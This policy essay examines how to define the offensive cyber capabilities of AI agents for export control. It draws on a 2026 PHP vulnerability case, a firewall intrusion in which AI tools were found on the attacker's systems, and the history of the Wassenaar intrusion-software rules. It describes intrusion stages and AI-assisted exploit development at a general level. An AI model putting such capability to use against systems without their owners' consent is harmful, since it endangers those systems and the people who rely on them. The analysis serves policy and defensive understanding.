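# Defining the offensive cyber capabilities of AI agents that should be controlled, while leaving defenders able to use them

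## What a rule on offensive cyber capability has to separate

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to get into computers without the owner's permission and read data, change it, take over the machine or do something else there. AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools and able to carry out many steps toward a goal without a human directing each one, now have a good deal of this ability. Governments and AI laboratories want to keep the most dangerous forms of it out of attackers' hands, and whoever writes a restriction has to define what it covers. The US government has already acted, issuing an order in June 2026 against two models made by the AI company Anthropic.

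The definition is hard to write because the ability is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both attacking and defending computers. People who secure software look for the same flaws as people who break into it, and they often have to attack the software to show that a flaw is real. When two flaws in the programming language PHP became public in October 2026, attackers and defenders got the same material to work with at almost the same time.

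### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is free software that runs some 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security*, by the security journalist Whittaker (2026). It contained a pair of serious vulnerabilities that the press called PHP2Shell. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Under the right conditions, these let a stranger with no password run commands on a web server.

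PHP's developers had partly known about the problem for two years. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces this knowledge to an outside audit in 2024, after which a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws. The team suspected that an attacker could use it but found no concrete way to do so. Some possible fixes would have broken existing websites, and the others would have forced many makers of PHP add-ons to make changes. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

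Earlier in 2026 the Foundation, a nonprofit that pays for much of PHP's upkeep, scanned the code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and it later added an OpenAI tool to check reports and exploits. An exploit is code or a sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability. On 30 July the security firm Calif began its own audit, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported an attack that ran code on a PHP server unconditionally. Whittaker writes that Calif used AI to develop the attack. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. From then on, fixing it was the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security.

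A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. The Foundation and its partners kept this one quiet for ten weeks while they prepared patches and got them to the largest web hosts. On 20 October the flaws' catalog numbers began to circulate online, and the PHP project released its fixes the next day. At least one attacker already knew of the flaw by then. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's threat researchers, who found an attempt against one of their decoy servers on 17 October and could not say how the attacker had learned of the flaw.

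Attackers rushed to exploit the flaws after the leak, but they mostly failed. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026, The Next Web) reported that by 22 October Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Four days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. The security group Unit 42 had meanwhile withdrawn its statement that an attack on a European government agency involved the flaws.

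By 30 October attackers had taken full control of Palo Alto Networks firewalls but had not compromised any site built on WordPress, the most common PHP application, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*. On 19 November the PHP project patched seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

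By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, on TechTarget, whether the industry had overreacted. Whittaker attributes the mild outcome partly to the secrecy largely holding and partly to the flaws being hard to exploit. Both explanations are plausible, and it is difficult to tell how much each contributed. The lack of reported victims is also weaker evidence of a mild outcome than it looks, because careful intruders leave little for victims to report.

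### One intrusion, stage by stage

An intrusion typically runs through five stages: reconnaissance, entry, gaining privileges, moving through the network and taking data. *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026), by the Israeli security firm Dream, is the fullest account of an intrusion that used the PHP flaws. Dream recovered the attacker's exploit, target lists and logs.

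Reconnaissance is the search for targets and for ways into them. The attacker used a Chinese search engine for internet-connected devices to find about 19,000 firewalls. The attacker then cut that list to about 5,000, then to devices in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and finally to 240 whose software matched a prepared exploit (Greig, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, 2026). To prepare the exploit, the attacker had obtained the firewall maker's software, taken it apart and built a profile for each of nine versions, according to The Hacker News' *Everything Is a Web Application, Including Your Firewall* (2026).

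The attacker got in through the PHP flaws, which let them run commands on a firewall, but only as a user with almost no rights. They then gained privileges by exploiting a vulnerability in the Linux operating system, which gave them full control of 24 firewalls and one management server. Most of this happened on 23 and 24 October.

On 22 of the firewalls, the attacker only left a backdoor. The other two appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government, where the attacker started moving through the network toward the directory of user accounts. The stolen data included credentials, private keys and a map of the network. Dream could not determine the extent of the damage.

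The term "zero-day" is also hard to apply here. The PHP project had published fixes two days before most of these attacks, so the flaws were already public, but the October releases covered only PHP 8.2 and later. The firewalls ran versions 8.0 and 7.4, which the project no longer supports. A rule that applied only to zero-days would need to specify whether it includes flaws that have been fixed in newer versions but not in the ones under attack.

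In such an operation, a model by itself would only take in text and produce text. Given PHP's source code, it might point to a suspicious function and stop there. An AI agent adds scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. With scaffolding, the same model can build a copy of PHP, send it a test request, read the error and try again, hundreds of times if necessary. Much of the labor in turning a suspicion into an exploit is this repeated testing.

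AI's role in the firewall intrusion is uncertain. Dream found Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code installed on the attacker's systems, along with an attack platform set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit, although the style of about 40 scripts suggested AI help. It did not think the operation was fully autonomous, whereas AI largely ran the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025.

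### What defenders do with the same skills

Six defensive activities come up again and again in arguments over cyber rules. Each looks a lot like some part of an intrusion.

| Defensive activity | Part of an intrusion it resembles | What differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanning one's own code | Reconnaissance: looking for a way in | The searcher maintains or relies on the code |
| Proving a flaw with a test exploit | Entry | The target is a test machine |
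| Authorized penetration testing, in which a hired team tries to break in | All five stages | The owner agreed beforehand |
| Reporting flaws across borders | Acquiring an exploit before entry | The recipient can fix the flaw |
| Incident response with malware analysis | Moving through the network and taking data, which responders retrace using the attacker's own tools | The victim wants the work done |
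| Patching | Reconnaissance (close study of the software) and gaining privileges (installing a fix takes administrator rights) | The change closes the flaw |

Almost everything in the right-hand column concerns permission, ownership or destination rather than technical skill, which makes it hard to define the dangerous capability in technical terms alone. Even ownership is an unreliable guide. PHP is open source, so anyone may download and scan the code, and at that stage Calif's audit and an attacker's search could look identical.

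Test exploits are the activity outsiders most easily mistake for an attack, and the PHP case shows why maintainers want them. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP security team worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The Foundation links this load to the growth of AI-assisted research. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team tries to reproduce each flaw before giving a verdict on the report. A working exploit quickly shows whether the flaw is real. An exploit also seems to have ended two years of hesitation over the 2024 suspicion, though the Foundation also blames that delay on its slow decision-making and thin staffing.

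Defenders may also have the more powerful exploit. The security firm Trail of Bits built a PHP2Shell exploit that worked against standard server setups with the usual protections switched on, SC Media UK reported. The firm's chief executive called it "production-grade", and the firm had not released it. At that point there was no public evidence that an attacker had an exploit as general, so a rule that ranked exploits only by power would have put a defender's at the top.

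### Export controls, criminal law and company policy

An export control restricts the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries and to foreign nationals. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use items. A control list describes each controlled item by its technical features. An exporter whose product fits an entry may need a license, which is permission to send that item to a given recipient. A license exception lets the exporter skip the application if the export meets stated conditions. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export.

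Suppose working exploits had been on the US export control list in August 2026, with a license required for every destination. A researcher in California would have needed a license to email the PHP attack to a maintainer in Europe, or to explain it in detail to a foreign colleague at the next desk. The patch came only ten weeks after Calif's report, and applying for licenses would have used up some of that time. An exception for vulnerability reports would have avoided most of these problems, provided it also covered the hosting companies that needed the patches early.

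Criminal law, by contrast, applies to conduct. Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime whatever tool the intruder used, and a penetration tester with the owner's consent faces little legal risk. But criminal law is hard to enforce against intruders abroad. Dream attributed the firewall intrusion to a Chinese actor, based on language and tools, and a US prosecutor would have trouble bringing such a person to court. Export controls apply before anybody has done harm, so they can help prevent it, but they can also burden people who would never do any.

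An AI company's release policy is its own decision about who may use a model and which requests the model should refuse. The company can change the policy overnight and can treat a hospital's security team differently from an anonymous user. But the policy covers only that company's products, and the intruder Dream described had access to AI from three developers.

### Two ways to get the definition wrong

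A draft definition can be too broad and cover defenders it should leave alone, or too narrow and miss attackers it was meant to stop.

A rule covering any AI agent that can turn a software flaw into a working exploit would include the kind of tool that helped Calif get PHP fixed. Narrowing the rule to agents that can carry out a whole intrusion without human help would leave Calif free to work, but also the firewall intruder, who on Dream's reading had AI assistance and not an autonomous attacker. Even the broad rule would not stop an attacker from using DeepSeek and Kimi if a single country applied it to its own companies, though it would still burden defenders there.

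The harm from over-inclusion is also harder to see than the harm from under-inclusion, which leads to incidents that investigators can count. When a rule covers too much, some flaws are never found or proven, and they go unnoticed until somebody uses one. Regulators who judge a rule by its incident reports will therefore tend to underrate the harm to defenders.

Drafting a rule involves a series of decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones. The drafter first chooses what to control: the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), access to the model, its outputs or the whole agent. The drafter then has to describe the capability in a way that separates attack from defense where the two differ. After that, the rule needs a threshold, a way to measure it, and someone with the authority to set it and decide how much of it to make public. The drafter also has to keep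 the capability available to defenders, allow for models that anyone can download or buy abroad, and test the wording on concrete cases before the rule takes effect. The 42 states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods to control, faced an earlier form of this problem in 2013, when they added "intrusion software" to their list.

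## The 2013 control on intrusion software and the failure of the 2015 US rule

In December 2013 the 41 countries then in the Wassenaar Arrangement added offensive cyber tools to their common control list. No multilateral export-control group had tried this before. Most members put the new entries into national law with little public argument. The United States published a draft rule in May 2015, received more than 260 comments, almost all negative, and dropped it. The negotiators had wanted to control a few commercial spyware products, but their wording also described a good deal of ordinary security work.

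### The spyware trade

After the Arab revolutions of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance and censorship technology. Anderson (2015) and five civil-society groups, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organization, set out the evidence in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*. Gamma, the maker of FinFisher, and the Italian firm Hacking Team sold governments software that takes over a person's phone or computer and can copy passwords, take screenshots and record through the microphone. The governments of Bahrain, Ethiopia and Morocco were accused of using these products against democracy activists, some of them in the United States. In July 2015 leaked files showed that Hacking Team's customers also included Saudi Arabia, Uzbekistan, Sudan and Russia.

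Lawsuits against surveillance companies had won publicity but, at least in the United States, little clear redress. An export license would let a government review the buyer before the sale. Anderson and the civil-society groups say France and the United Kingdom proposed the controls. *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (Wolf, 2016) dates the original proposal to 2012. Wolf, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, cites Hacking Team, Gamma and the French exploit seller Vupen as examples of intended targets.

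### The definition, clause by clause

*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the US rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, gives the Wassenaar definition of "intrusion software" in full. The definition combines a test of what the software gets past with a test of what it then does.

Under one part of the definition, the software must hide from "monitoring tools" or "defeat" a device's "protective countermeasures", and someone must have "specially designed" or altered it for that purpose. Monitoring tools are products such as antivirus programs, firewalls and intrusion detection systems. Protective countermeasures are techniques that help code run safely, and the definition gives three examples. Data execution prevention stops a computer from running instructions from memory meant for data. Address space layout randomization shuffles where things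 are stored in memory so that an attacker cannot predict their locations. Sandboxing confines a program to a closed-off part of the system.

The software must also do at least one of two things. It may extract data from a device or modify the data there. Or it may change the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program runs "externally provided instructions". Put together, the definition reads:

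(evades monitoring tools OR defeats protective countermeasures) AND (takes or changes data OR makes a program run outside instructions)

FinFisher easily fits the definition, but so does almost any exploit that works on a modern computer. Modern computers normally have the protections the definition describes, so an exploit generally has to defeat them, and most exploits are meant to make a program run instructions from outside. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, noted in comments on the US rule that researchers often demonstrate a flaw on Windows by making the vulnerable program open the Calculator. This is harmless, but the program would never normally do it, and the instructions come from outside. BIS maintained that software which "only leaves evidence of a successful security breach" fell outside the definition. Bratus replied that leaving such evidence already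 requires running instructions from outside, and the text of the definition seems to support him.

BIS read the definition as leaving out malware designed to destroy data or systems, such as a pure data-wiping program, while on Bratus's reading it covered a demonstration with the Calculator. BIS's reading is odd because deleting a file would seem to modify user data. It also fits poorly with the government's own case for the control. *Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen* (2016), the testimony of a senior State Department official, opens with the destructive 2014 attack on Sony Pictures as an example of the threat.

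The definition does not mention permission, although the officials who negotiated and applied it seem to have assumed that it did. Wolf paraphrased it as software designed to "covertly" gain access to a device. Ann Ganzer, who headed the US delegation to Wassenaar, explained the intent at a congressional hearing in January 2016. In the hearing record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2017), Ganzer describes purpose-built suites of software that a malicious operator runs "without the systems owner's knowledge" and adds that "that is what we thought we controlled". The definition contains neither the word "covertly" nor any mention of an owner. The closest it comes to covertness is avoiding detection by antivirus software, but a hired penetration tester has to do that too, to show the client whether a real intruder could.

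### Controlled tools and uncontrolled malware

Intrusion software itself needed no license. According to Wolf, the negotiators left it out because anyone with an infected device could otherwise unknowingly become an exporter, for instance by forwarding an infected email to another country. They instead controlled the platforms that create and run intrusion software, and the knowledge needed to develop it. This produced five related entries in the US proposal.

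| Entry | What it covered | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4A005 | Systems, equipment and components for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software | A server built to run a spyware operation |
| 4D004 | Software for the same four purposes | The console from which an operator controls infected phones |
| 4D001.a | Software for developing or producing the items above | A toolkit for building such consoles |
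| 4E001.a | Technology, meaning technical know-how, for the items above | Design documents for the console |
| 4E001.c | Technology required for developing intrusion software | An unpublished explanation of how to build a reliable exploit |

A spyware console does all four things listed in entry 4D004, but a product had to do only one of them to be controlled. Software that a defender uses to run captured malware and watch its behavior does two of them, because it "operates" intrusion software and "communicates" with it.

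The layered design also put the exemptions in the wrong place. The definition of intrusion software exempts debuggers (programs for examining other programs as they run), reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (which run virtual machines), copy-protection software and software for tracking lost equipment. But intrusion software itself needed no license anyway, and an exempted debugger could still count as software for generating intrusion software. Anderson and the groups raised this problem over Immunity Debugger, which its maker advertises as a "powerful new way to write exploits".

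The entry for know-how, 4E001.c, covered intrusion software itself rather than the platforms. An exporter could send an exploit abroad without a license but might need one to explain how to build it. This entry worried Commerce most when it began drafting. "Published" information was exempt, as it is under US export rules generally, but much security work stays private, at least until a patch is ready.

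### The proposal of 20 May 2015

BIS usually puts Wassenaar changes straight into a final rule. This time it published a proposal first, with 60 days for public comment, because its staff suspected the entries were broader than they had understood. BIS conceded in the notice that the rule's impact "is unknown to BIS".

The proposed terms were still strict. Exporters would have needed a license for every destination except Canada. BIS would have removed nearly all the license exceptions, including those for mass-market software and for trade with close allies, and kept only parts of the one for government business, such as exports to the US government. Many security products contain encryption and were exported under a separate exception for encryption items, which they would also have lost. BIS expected to make up for this by issuing broad licenses for certain users and destinations.

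Reviewers would have looked favorably on exports to most US companies and their subsidiaries, to commercial partners in a set of friendly countries and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They would have judged other cases individually, considering human rights among other factors. But by default, BIS would have denied licenses for any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit is, roughly, software that alters a system from within and hides its own presence. Applicants for intrusion items would have had to explain how their product prevented such functions, or state that it had them, and BIS could have demanded the relevant source code.

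The proposal defined neither "zero-day" nor "rootkit". Anderson and the groups noted that some security specialists call any unpublished vulnerability a zero-day, while others mean any unpatched one. Bratus observed that antivirus products use rootkit techniques to watch the system they protect, so using such a technique does not make a product an attacker's tool. BIS explained that a product that contains a zero-day exploit or is built to deliver one is "presumed to be offensive by design". It expected few, if any, license applications for such products.

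BIS gave that explanation in a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) that it put on its website as queries came in. In the FAQ, which Bratus quotes at length, BIS tried to narrow the rule. It said researchers could freely export exploits and malware samples, and could share information on how to find a vulnerability, what caused it and how to test it. They would need a license for the platforms and for unpublished know-how on making an exploit that defeats protections "reliably and predictably". BIS knew of no defensive tools that the rule would cover apart from penetration-testing products, and it asked the public to name any others.

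### Four cases

The rule did not cover an ordinary fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which of them make it crash. An input that merely crashes a program is not intrusion software, so the fuzzer does not "generate" any. BIS confirmed in the FAQ that information on testing, "including fuzzing", needed no license. Bratus described research at Carnegie Mellon University, Microsoft and several startups on programs that go further, finding a flaw and then writing a working exploit to prove that it matters. Such a program does generate intrusion software, so 4D004 would have covered it. An AI agent that looks for flaws would likewise have come under the entry once it wrote test exploits to prove them.

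Penetration-testing frameworks were the clearest case of tools the rule would have controlled. A framework such as Metasploit, Core Impact or Canvas holds a library of exploits, adapts one to the target, delivers it and controls the machine afterward. Those functions match "generation", "delivery", "operation" and "communication" in 4D004, and Bureau of Industry and Security staff named penetration-testing products in the preamble as an example of what the entries cover. Published software was exempt, so the rule would have covered commercial products and any private additions to free ones, but not the free tools themselves, which Bratus wrongly included.

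Bratus's letter also includes an example from Iván Arce, co-founder of the company that makes Core Impact. He imagined an administrator at a US corporation's foreign subsidiary who wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. Headquarters already owns Canvas, but the proposal had no exception for transfers within a company. Headquarters would have had to apply for a license before sending Canvas to the subsidiary, or else run the test from the United States, perhaps after loosening some of the network's defenses. The presumption of denial for tools that "support" zero-day exploits would have made a license harder to get, because a framework that accepts new exploits as plug-in modules supports them even if it ships with none.

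In the third case, an American researcher sends a proof-of-concept exploit to a software vendor in Germany. The code probably meets the definition of intrusion software, but the rule did not control intrusion software itself, and BIS confirmed that the researcher could send it without a license. The accompanying explanation, however, might contain technology "required" for the "development" of intrusion software, which 4E001.c controlled. The researcher could explain what caused the flaw but would have needed a license to explain how to make the exploit work reliably against standard protections. If the parties intended to publish the information, the researcher needed no license for any of it.

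One FAQ answer allowed researchers to submit a working exploit, but another forbade them from sharing controlled information on preparing it for delivery. The Electronic Frontier Foundation could not see how a researcher could submit the exploit without also revealing that information. It also asked about flaws that a vendor patches but never discloses, which the exemption for published information would not cover. Bratus was more concerned that a vendor that gets code without an explanation may write a patch that blocks that particular exploit but leaves the underlying flaw open.

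This entry also would have done little to hold attackers back. Anderson and the groups compared bug reports with what the leaked emails showed exploit brokers had sent to Hacking Team, and found no substantial difference. Both contained code and a description, and they differed in the buyer and the contract. A buyer can usually work out the technique from the code and swap the harmless payload for a harmful one. The rule therefore controlled the explanation of the technique, which a vendor needed for a good patch, but not the code, which an attacker could make do with.

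In the fourth case, a security product patches other companies' programs, sometimes while they are running. BlackIce, an early firewall for personal computers, altered the core of Windows so that Windows ran BlackIce's instructions at certain points. This fits the clause about changing a program's standard execution path almost word for word. Whether the rest of the definition applied depends on what "defeat" means. BIS argued that automatic updaters and antivirus programs interact with protective countermeasures but do not defeat them. This is plausible for a vendor that updates its own product. But a third party that patches an old power plant's software, long after the original vendor has stopped supporting it, may have to get around integrity checks meant to prevent such changes, which Bratus read as defeating them.

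On that reading, the patch is intrusion software, which is not itself controlled, but the tool that installs it is controlled under 4D004 as software for "delivery". The definition's examples of protective countermeasures do not include integrity checks, but they are only illustrations, so the wording probably covered at least some third-party patching tools. BIS also stated incorrectly in the FAQ that the definition "explicitly excluded" antivirus software. The definition mentions antivirus software only as an example of the monitoring tools that intrusion software evades.

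### The objections

Many commenters named other defensive products, as BIS had invited them to. Bratus's list includes malware sandboxes, the sealed environments where antivirus companies run captured malware to study it, and rescue tools for ransomware victims. Cisco had recently released a rescue tool that exploited a flaw in the ransomware TeslaCrypt to recover the key and unlock the victim's files. Such a tool defeats protections, extracts data and fits any technical description of an exploit. Hacking competitions and training courses would have had similar trouble, because students practice on deliberately vulnerable programs.

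Companies complained mostly about the number of licenses. Cheri McGuire of the security company Symantec told the U.S. House of Representatives hearing that Symantec would need at least 1,000 new licenses, compared with fewer than a dozen at the time, and that preparing an application took six months on average. BIS had estimated that the paperwork for its standard application form took 58 minutes. Symantec had an interest in giving a high number of licenses, and McGuire called the number a preliminary assessment, but BIS had no estimate of its own for comparison.

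Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware used a real bug report to show how many licenses one case would require. The researcher was in Poland, and the researcher's parent company was in the Netherlands. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and its programmers wrote the patch in India. Mulholland counted at least four licenses between countries and several more for foreign nationals in VMware's American offices. His count is rough, since it includes a license for Canada, which the US proposal exempted, and leaves out India. It also assumes exploit code was controlled, which BIS had denied. But the teams also had to discuss how the exploit worked, and that discussion could well have needed licenses.

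Microsoft's lawyer Cristin Goodwin described three scenarios at the hearing, some more convincing than others. In one, a German infrastructure company calls in American specialists to find an intruder on its network, but they have to wait for a license before they can bring their tools. The text would require that license if the tools contain or control exploits. In another, an American researcher wants to share an analysis of malware with an American vendor. That would need a license only if a foreign national received the analysis, which would count as a deemed export.

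Deemed exports mattered a great deal to universities. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign nationals, and the group often worked under nondisclosure agreements, which manufacturers required before letting it study equipment such as "smart grid" devices. Research under these agreements did not qualify for the exemption for published information. BIS had added to the worry by writing in the preamble that controlled technology "includes proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

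Other critics doubted that an export control could work on software at all, because criminals do not apply for licenses and Brazil, India and China were outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Goodwin also pointed out that Italy, which had adopted the control, gave Hacking Team a license to go on selling, although leaked emails showed sales to Ethiopia and Sudan. This weakens the case for the control, since Hacking Team was one of the companies it was written for. But the definition did cover Hacking Team's product, so the example reflects more on Italy's licensing decision than on the definition.

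### The case for the control

Van Diepen told Congress that most other Wassenaar members, 31 by Ganzer's count, had applied the control for more than a year "without apparent controversy". If the definition were as unworkable as its critics claimed, there would probably have been some sign of it in those countries.

There were a few signs of harm in other member countries. McGuire told the U.S. House hearing that Symantec was holding back a product in one country while its lawyers worked out what the rules there required, and that members interpreted the same text very differently. Mulholland mentioned a US company that had pulled out of a long-running security conference in Japan. Mulholland thought the other members had seen little harm because they had little industry for the control to affect. That seems unfair to several of them, and a likelier reason is that they applied the text less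 strictly.

The US proposal made the control stricter than the Wassenaar text required. Wassenaar's General Software Note exempts software that is generally available to the public, and Anderson and the groups objected that the US proposal left this exemption out while other countries' versions kept it. The United States also added the presumption of denial for zero-day and rootkit capabilities. Van Diepen noted that the entries were on the least sensitive part of the Wassenaar list, which gave each government a lot of freedom in applying them. He conceded that the US proposal had "missed the mark".

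Anderson and the groups wanted a control and thought BIS could fix this one without going back to Wassenaar. They recommended restoring the mass-market exemption, offering broad licenses for defensive use by private parties and deleting the language on zero-days and rootkits. They also proposed limiting the entry on know-how to government, military and law enforcement users. When reviewing applications, BIS would consider the buyer, the intended use and the seller's marketing material, because companies advertise spyware to police and intelligence agencies quite differently from how they advertise a testing tool to a bank. Most of these changes would have based the control on who gets the software and why, instead of on what it does.

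Symantec, VMware, Microsoft and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, argued that the Wassenaar text was at fault and that only renegotiating it could fix the problem. The four cases partly support both sides. Restoring the mass-market exemption would have freed many penetration-testing products. But the problems with explaining an exploit to a foreign vendor and with third-party patching came from wording that every member had agreed to. The United States could have softened that wording for its own exporters, but a researcher in Poland would still have depended on how Poland interpreted it.

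Another new Wassenaar control in the same proposal, on systems that monitor a country's internet traffic, drew far fewer comments. It covered only systems that did all five of the following on a network as large as a national backbone: analyze traffic at the application level, extract content and metadata, index them, search by personal details such as names or email addresses, and map people's relationships. Far fewer companies sell such systems than use exploits, which explains part of the difference. But a product is also much less likely to meet a definition by accident if it must do all five things than if it must do only one of four.

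### The end of the proposal

The comment period closed on 20 July 2015. Wolf counted more than 260 comments, "virtually all of them negative", and in December 125 members of Congress signed a letter of concern to the president's national security adviser. At the January hearing, Wolf could say only that BIS would not adopt the rule as proposed. The Department of Homeland Security, whose job includes defending civilian government networks, also wanted the government to reexamine the rule.

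Members of Congress wanted to know how the text had advanced so far. Commerce had shown the original idea to the relevant technical advisory committees of industry volunteers, and none had objected. Wolf told the hearing that everyone had thought the control would affect very few products. He also wrote that security specialists read its terms differently than export-control officials did. The committees evidently did not include enough people who wrote exploits or handled bug reports for a living, and Wolf planned to recruit more experts in the field.

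Ganzer gave the hearing much the same account from the State Department's side. Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016) quotes Ganzer's testimony that, with the information available by then, "clearly we would have negotiated differently", but Ganzer thought it premature to promise a renegotiation, which would need the agreement of all 41 members. Maurer (2016) quotes a letter, announced on 1 March, seven weeks after the hearing, in which Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker reported that the United States had proposed to eliminate the control on technology for developing intrusion software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the rule that replaced the 2015 draft, confirms that the government chose to renegotiate the text at Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 instead of amending its own proposal.

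## How the control was rewritten, and what it achieved

American negotiators returned to Wassenaar in 2016 to ask for the control on know-how to be dropped, and they also tried to remove the term "intrusion software" altogether, according to Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*. The other members kept the term and its definition, but over two years they agreed to change the verbs that describe the controlled tools and to exempt some defensive work. These changes quieted most of the American protest but seem to have had little effect on the spyware trade.

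### The changes of 2016 and 2017

*United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* (Hall, 2016) gives the control's 2013 wording, and BIS's Federal Register notice (2021) gives the wording that replaced it.

| Part of the control | 2013 | After 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of intrusion software | Evades monitoring or defeats protections, and takes or changes data or makes a program run outside instructions | No change |
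| Platforms (4A005 and 4D004) | For the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For its "generation, command and control, or delivery" |
| Software that installs updates | No specific exclusion | Outside the control if it does nothing else and the system's owner or administrator authorizes the update |
| Know-how (4E001.a and 4E001.c) | Needs a license unless published | Also free when shared for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response |

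"Operation" and "communication" describe what anyone does when running captured malware to study it. "Command and control" is the security industry's term for how an intruder directs compromised machines. The maker of a malware sandbox therefore has a good argument that the new wording excludes the product. A spyware console is still covered, and so is a commercial penetration-testing framework, because a hired tester directs the client's machines in the same way. The new wording also keeps "generation", so the entry still covers a program specially designed to find flaws and write exploits for them.

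The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) for the 2016 meeting shows that members amended the opening words of both platform entries that year. Its *Summary of Changes* (2017) for the following year lists only the new exclusions. The US delegation apparently won the new verbs in 2016 and the exclusions in 2017. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, instead dates the verbs to December 2017 and describes the 2016 meeting as a failure for the United States.

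The exclusion for updates requires the owner or administrator of the system being updated to authorize the update, as Dechert's *Export Controls* (2017) explains. This made the owner's permission part of the control for the first time. The exclusion should cover a third party that patches an old power plant's software at the plant's request, one of the cases that the 2013 text handled badly.

Members defined the other two exemptions by recipient and purpose. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a vulnerability to, or analyzing it with, the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging "necessary information" about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Neither definition depends on the technique involved, so an explanation of how to defeat a memory protection can go freely to a vendor's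 engineer but may need a license to go to an exploit broker. Members also added a note preserving each government's right to check that an exporter qualifies.

Both exemptions cover only know-how, so the Wassenaar text does not exempt a controlled tool that a team sends abroad to deal with a break-in.

### The bug report, sent again

Under the 2015 proposal, an American researcher could send a German vendor a working exploit but might have needed a license to explain how to build it. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) say the researcher needs no authorization for either. The exploit was never on the control list, and the explanation is exempt when its purpose is to get the flaw fixed. The exemption applies even if the information is never published, which answers one of the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections from 2015.

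The exemption plausibly also covers every exchange in VMware's more complicated case, because the people involved, in Poland, North America and India, were all working on the fix. Since the exemption is part of the common list, it should also appear in Polish law. BIS counts network administrators, organizers of bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and product developers among the people who can be responsible for a fix. Web hosts that receive a patch early, as they did in the PHP case, would presumably qualify as administrators.

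The exemption does not cover recipients who have no such responsibility. Researchers often discuss exploitation techniques with each other before anyone has a particular flaw to fix, and commenters asked BIS to exempt this too. BIS declined in its final rule, published in the Federal Register (2022), because it thought that much of what the commenters described had never been controlled, such as information on attackers' tactics or on which products were vulnerable. BIS was right about those examples, but its answer does not help two researchers who want to swap an unpublished method for making exploits reliable. They can rely on the rules for fundamental research if they intend to publish, and otherwise they need a license or a license exception.

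### License Exception ACE

The US rule of October 2021 added the Wassenaar entries to the American control list and created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lifts the license requirement for most exports. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original Wassenaar agreement, and BIS revised it that May.

An exporter using ACE first checks whether it covers the item. The exception covers the intrusion platforms, the software and know-how for building them, the know-how for developing intrusion software, and the systems for monitoring a country's internet traffic that Wassenaar also listed in 2013. Many products don't need the exception. Published software remains exempt, and a penetration-testing product with working encryption stays under older encryption entries, which have their own exception. Since penetration-testing products typically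 use encryption, the new entries probably cover fewer of them than the wording suggests.

The exporter then looks at the destination. ACE is never available for country groups E:1 and E:2, which include Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

ACE also depends on who receives the item. Government users from any country in the wider Group D, which includes China, Israel and Taiwan, cannot receive items under it. "Government" includes anyone acting on a government's behalf and, since the 2022 revision, explicitly includes utilities and transport operators in which a government holds at least 25% of the voting shares. Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan have narrow allowances. Their national incident response teams may receive tools and information for handling incidents, and their police and courts may receive digital traces of certain attacks as evidence.

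Private users are restricted only if they are in country groups D:1 or D:5, both of which include China. Even there, ACE allows intrusion items to be sent without a license to US subsidiaries, banks and other financial firms, insurers and civilian medical institutions, and to other private users for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. It also permits most deemed exports, which solves much of the problem Bratus had with his foreign graduate students. An Iranian student, or a student acting for the Chinese government, would still need a license to receive controlled know-how.

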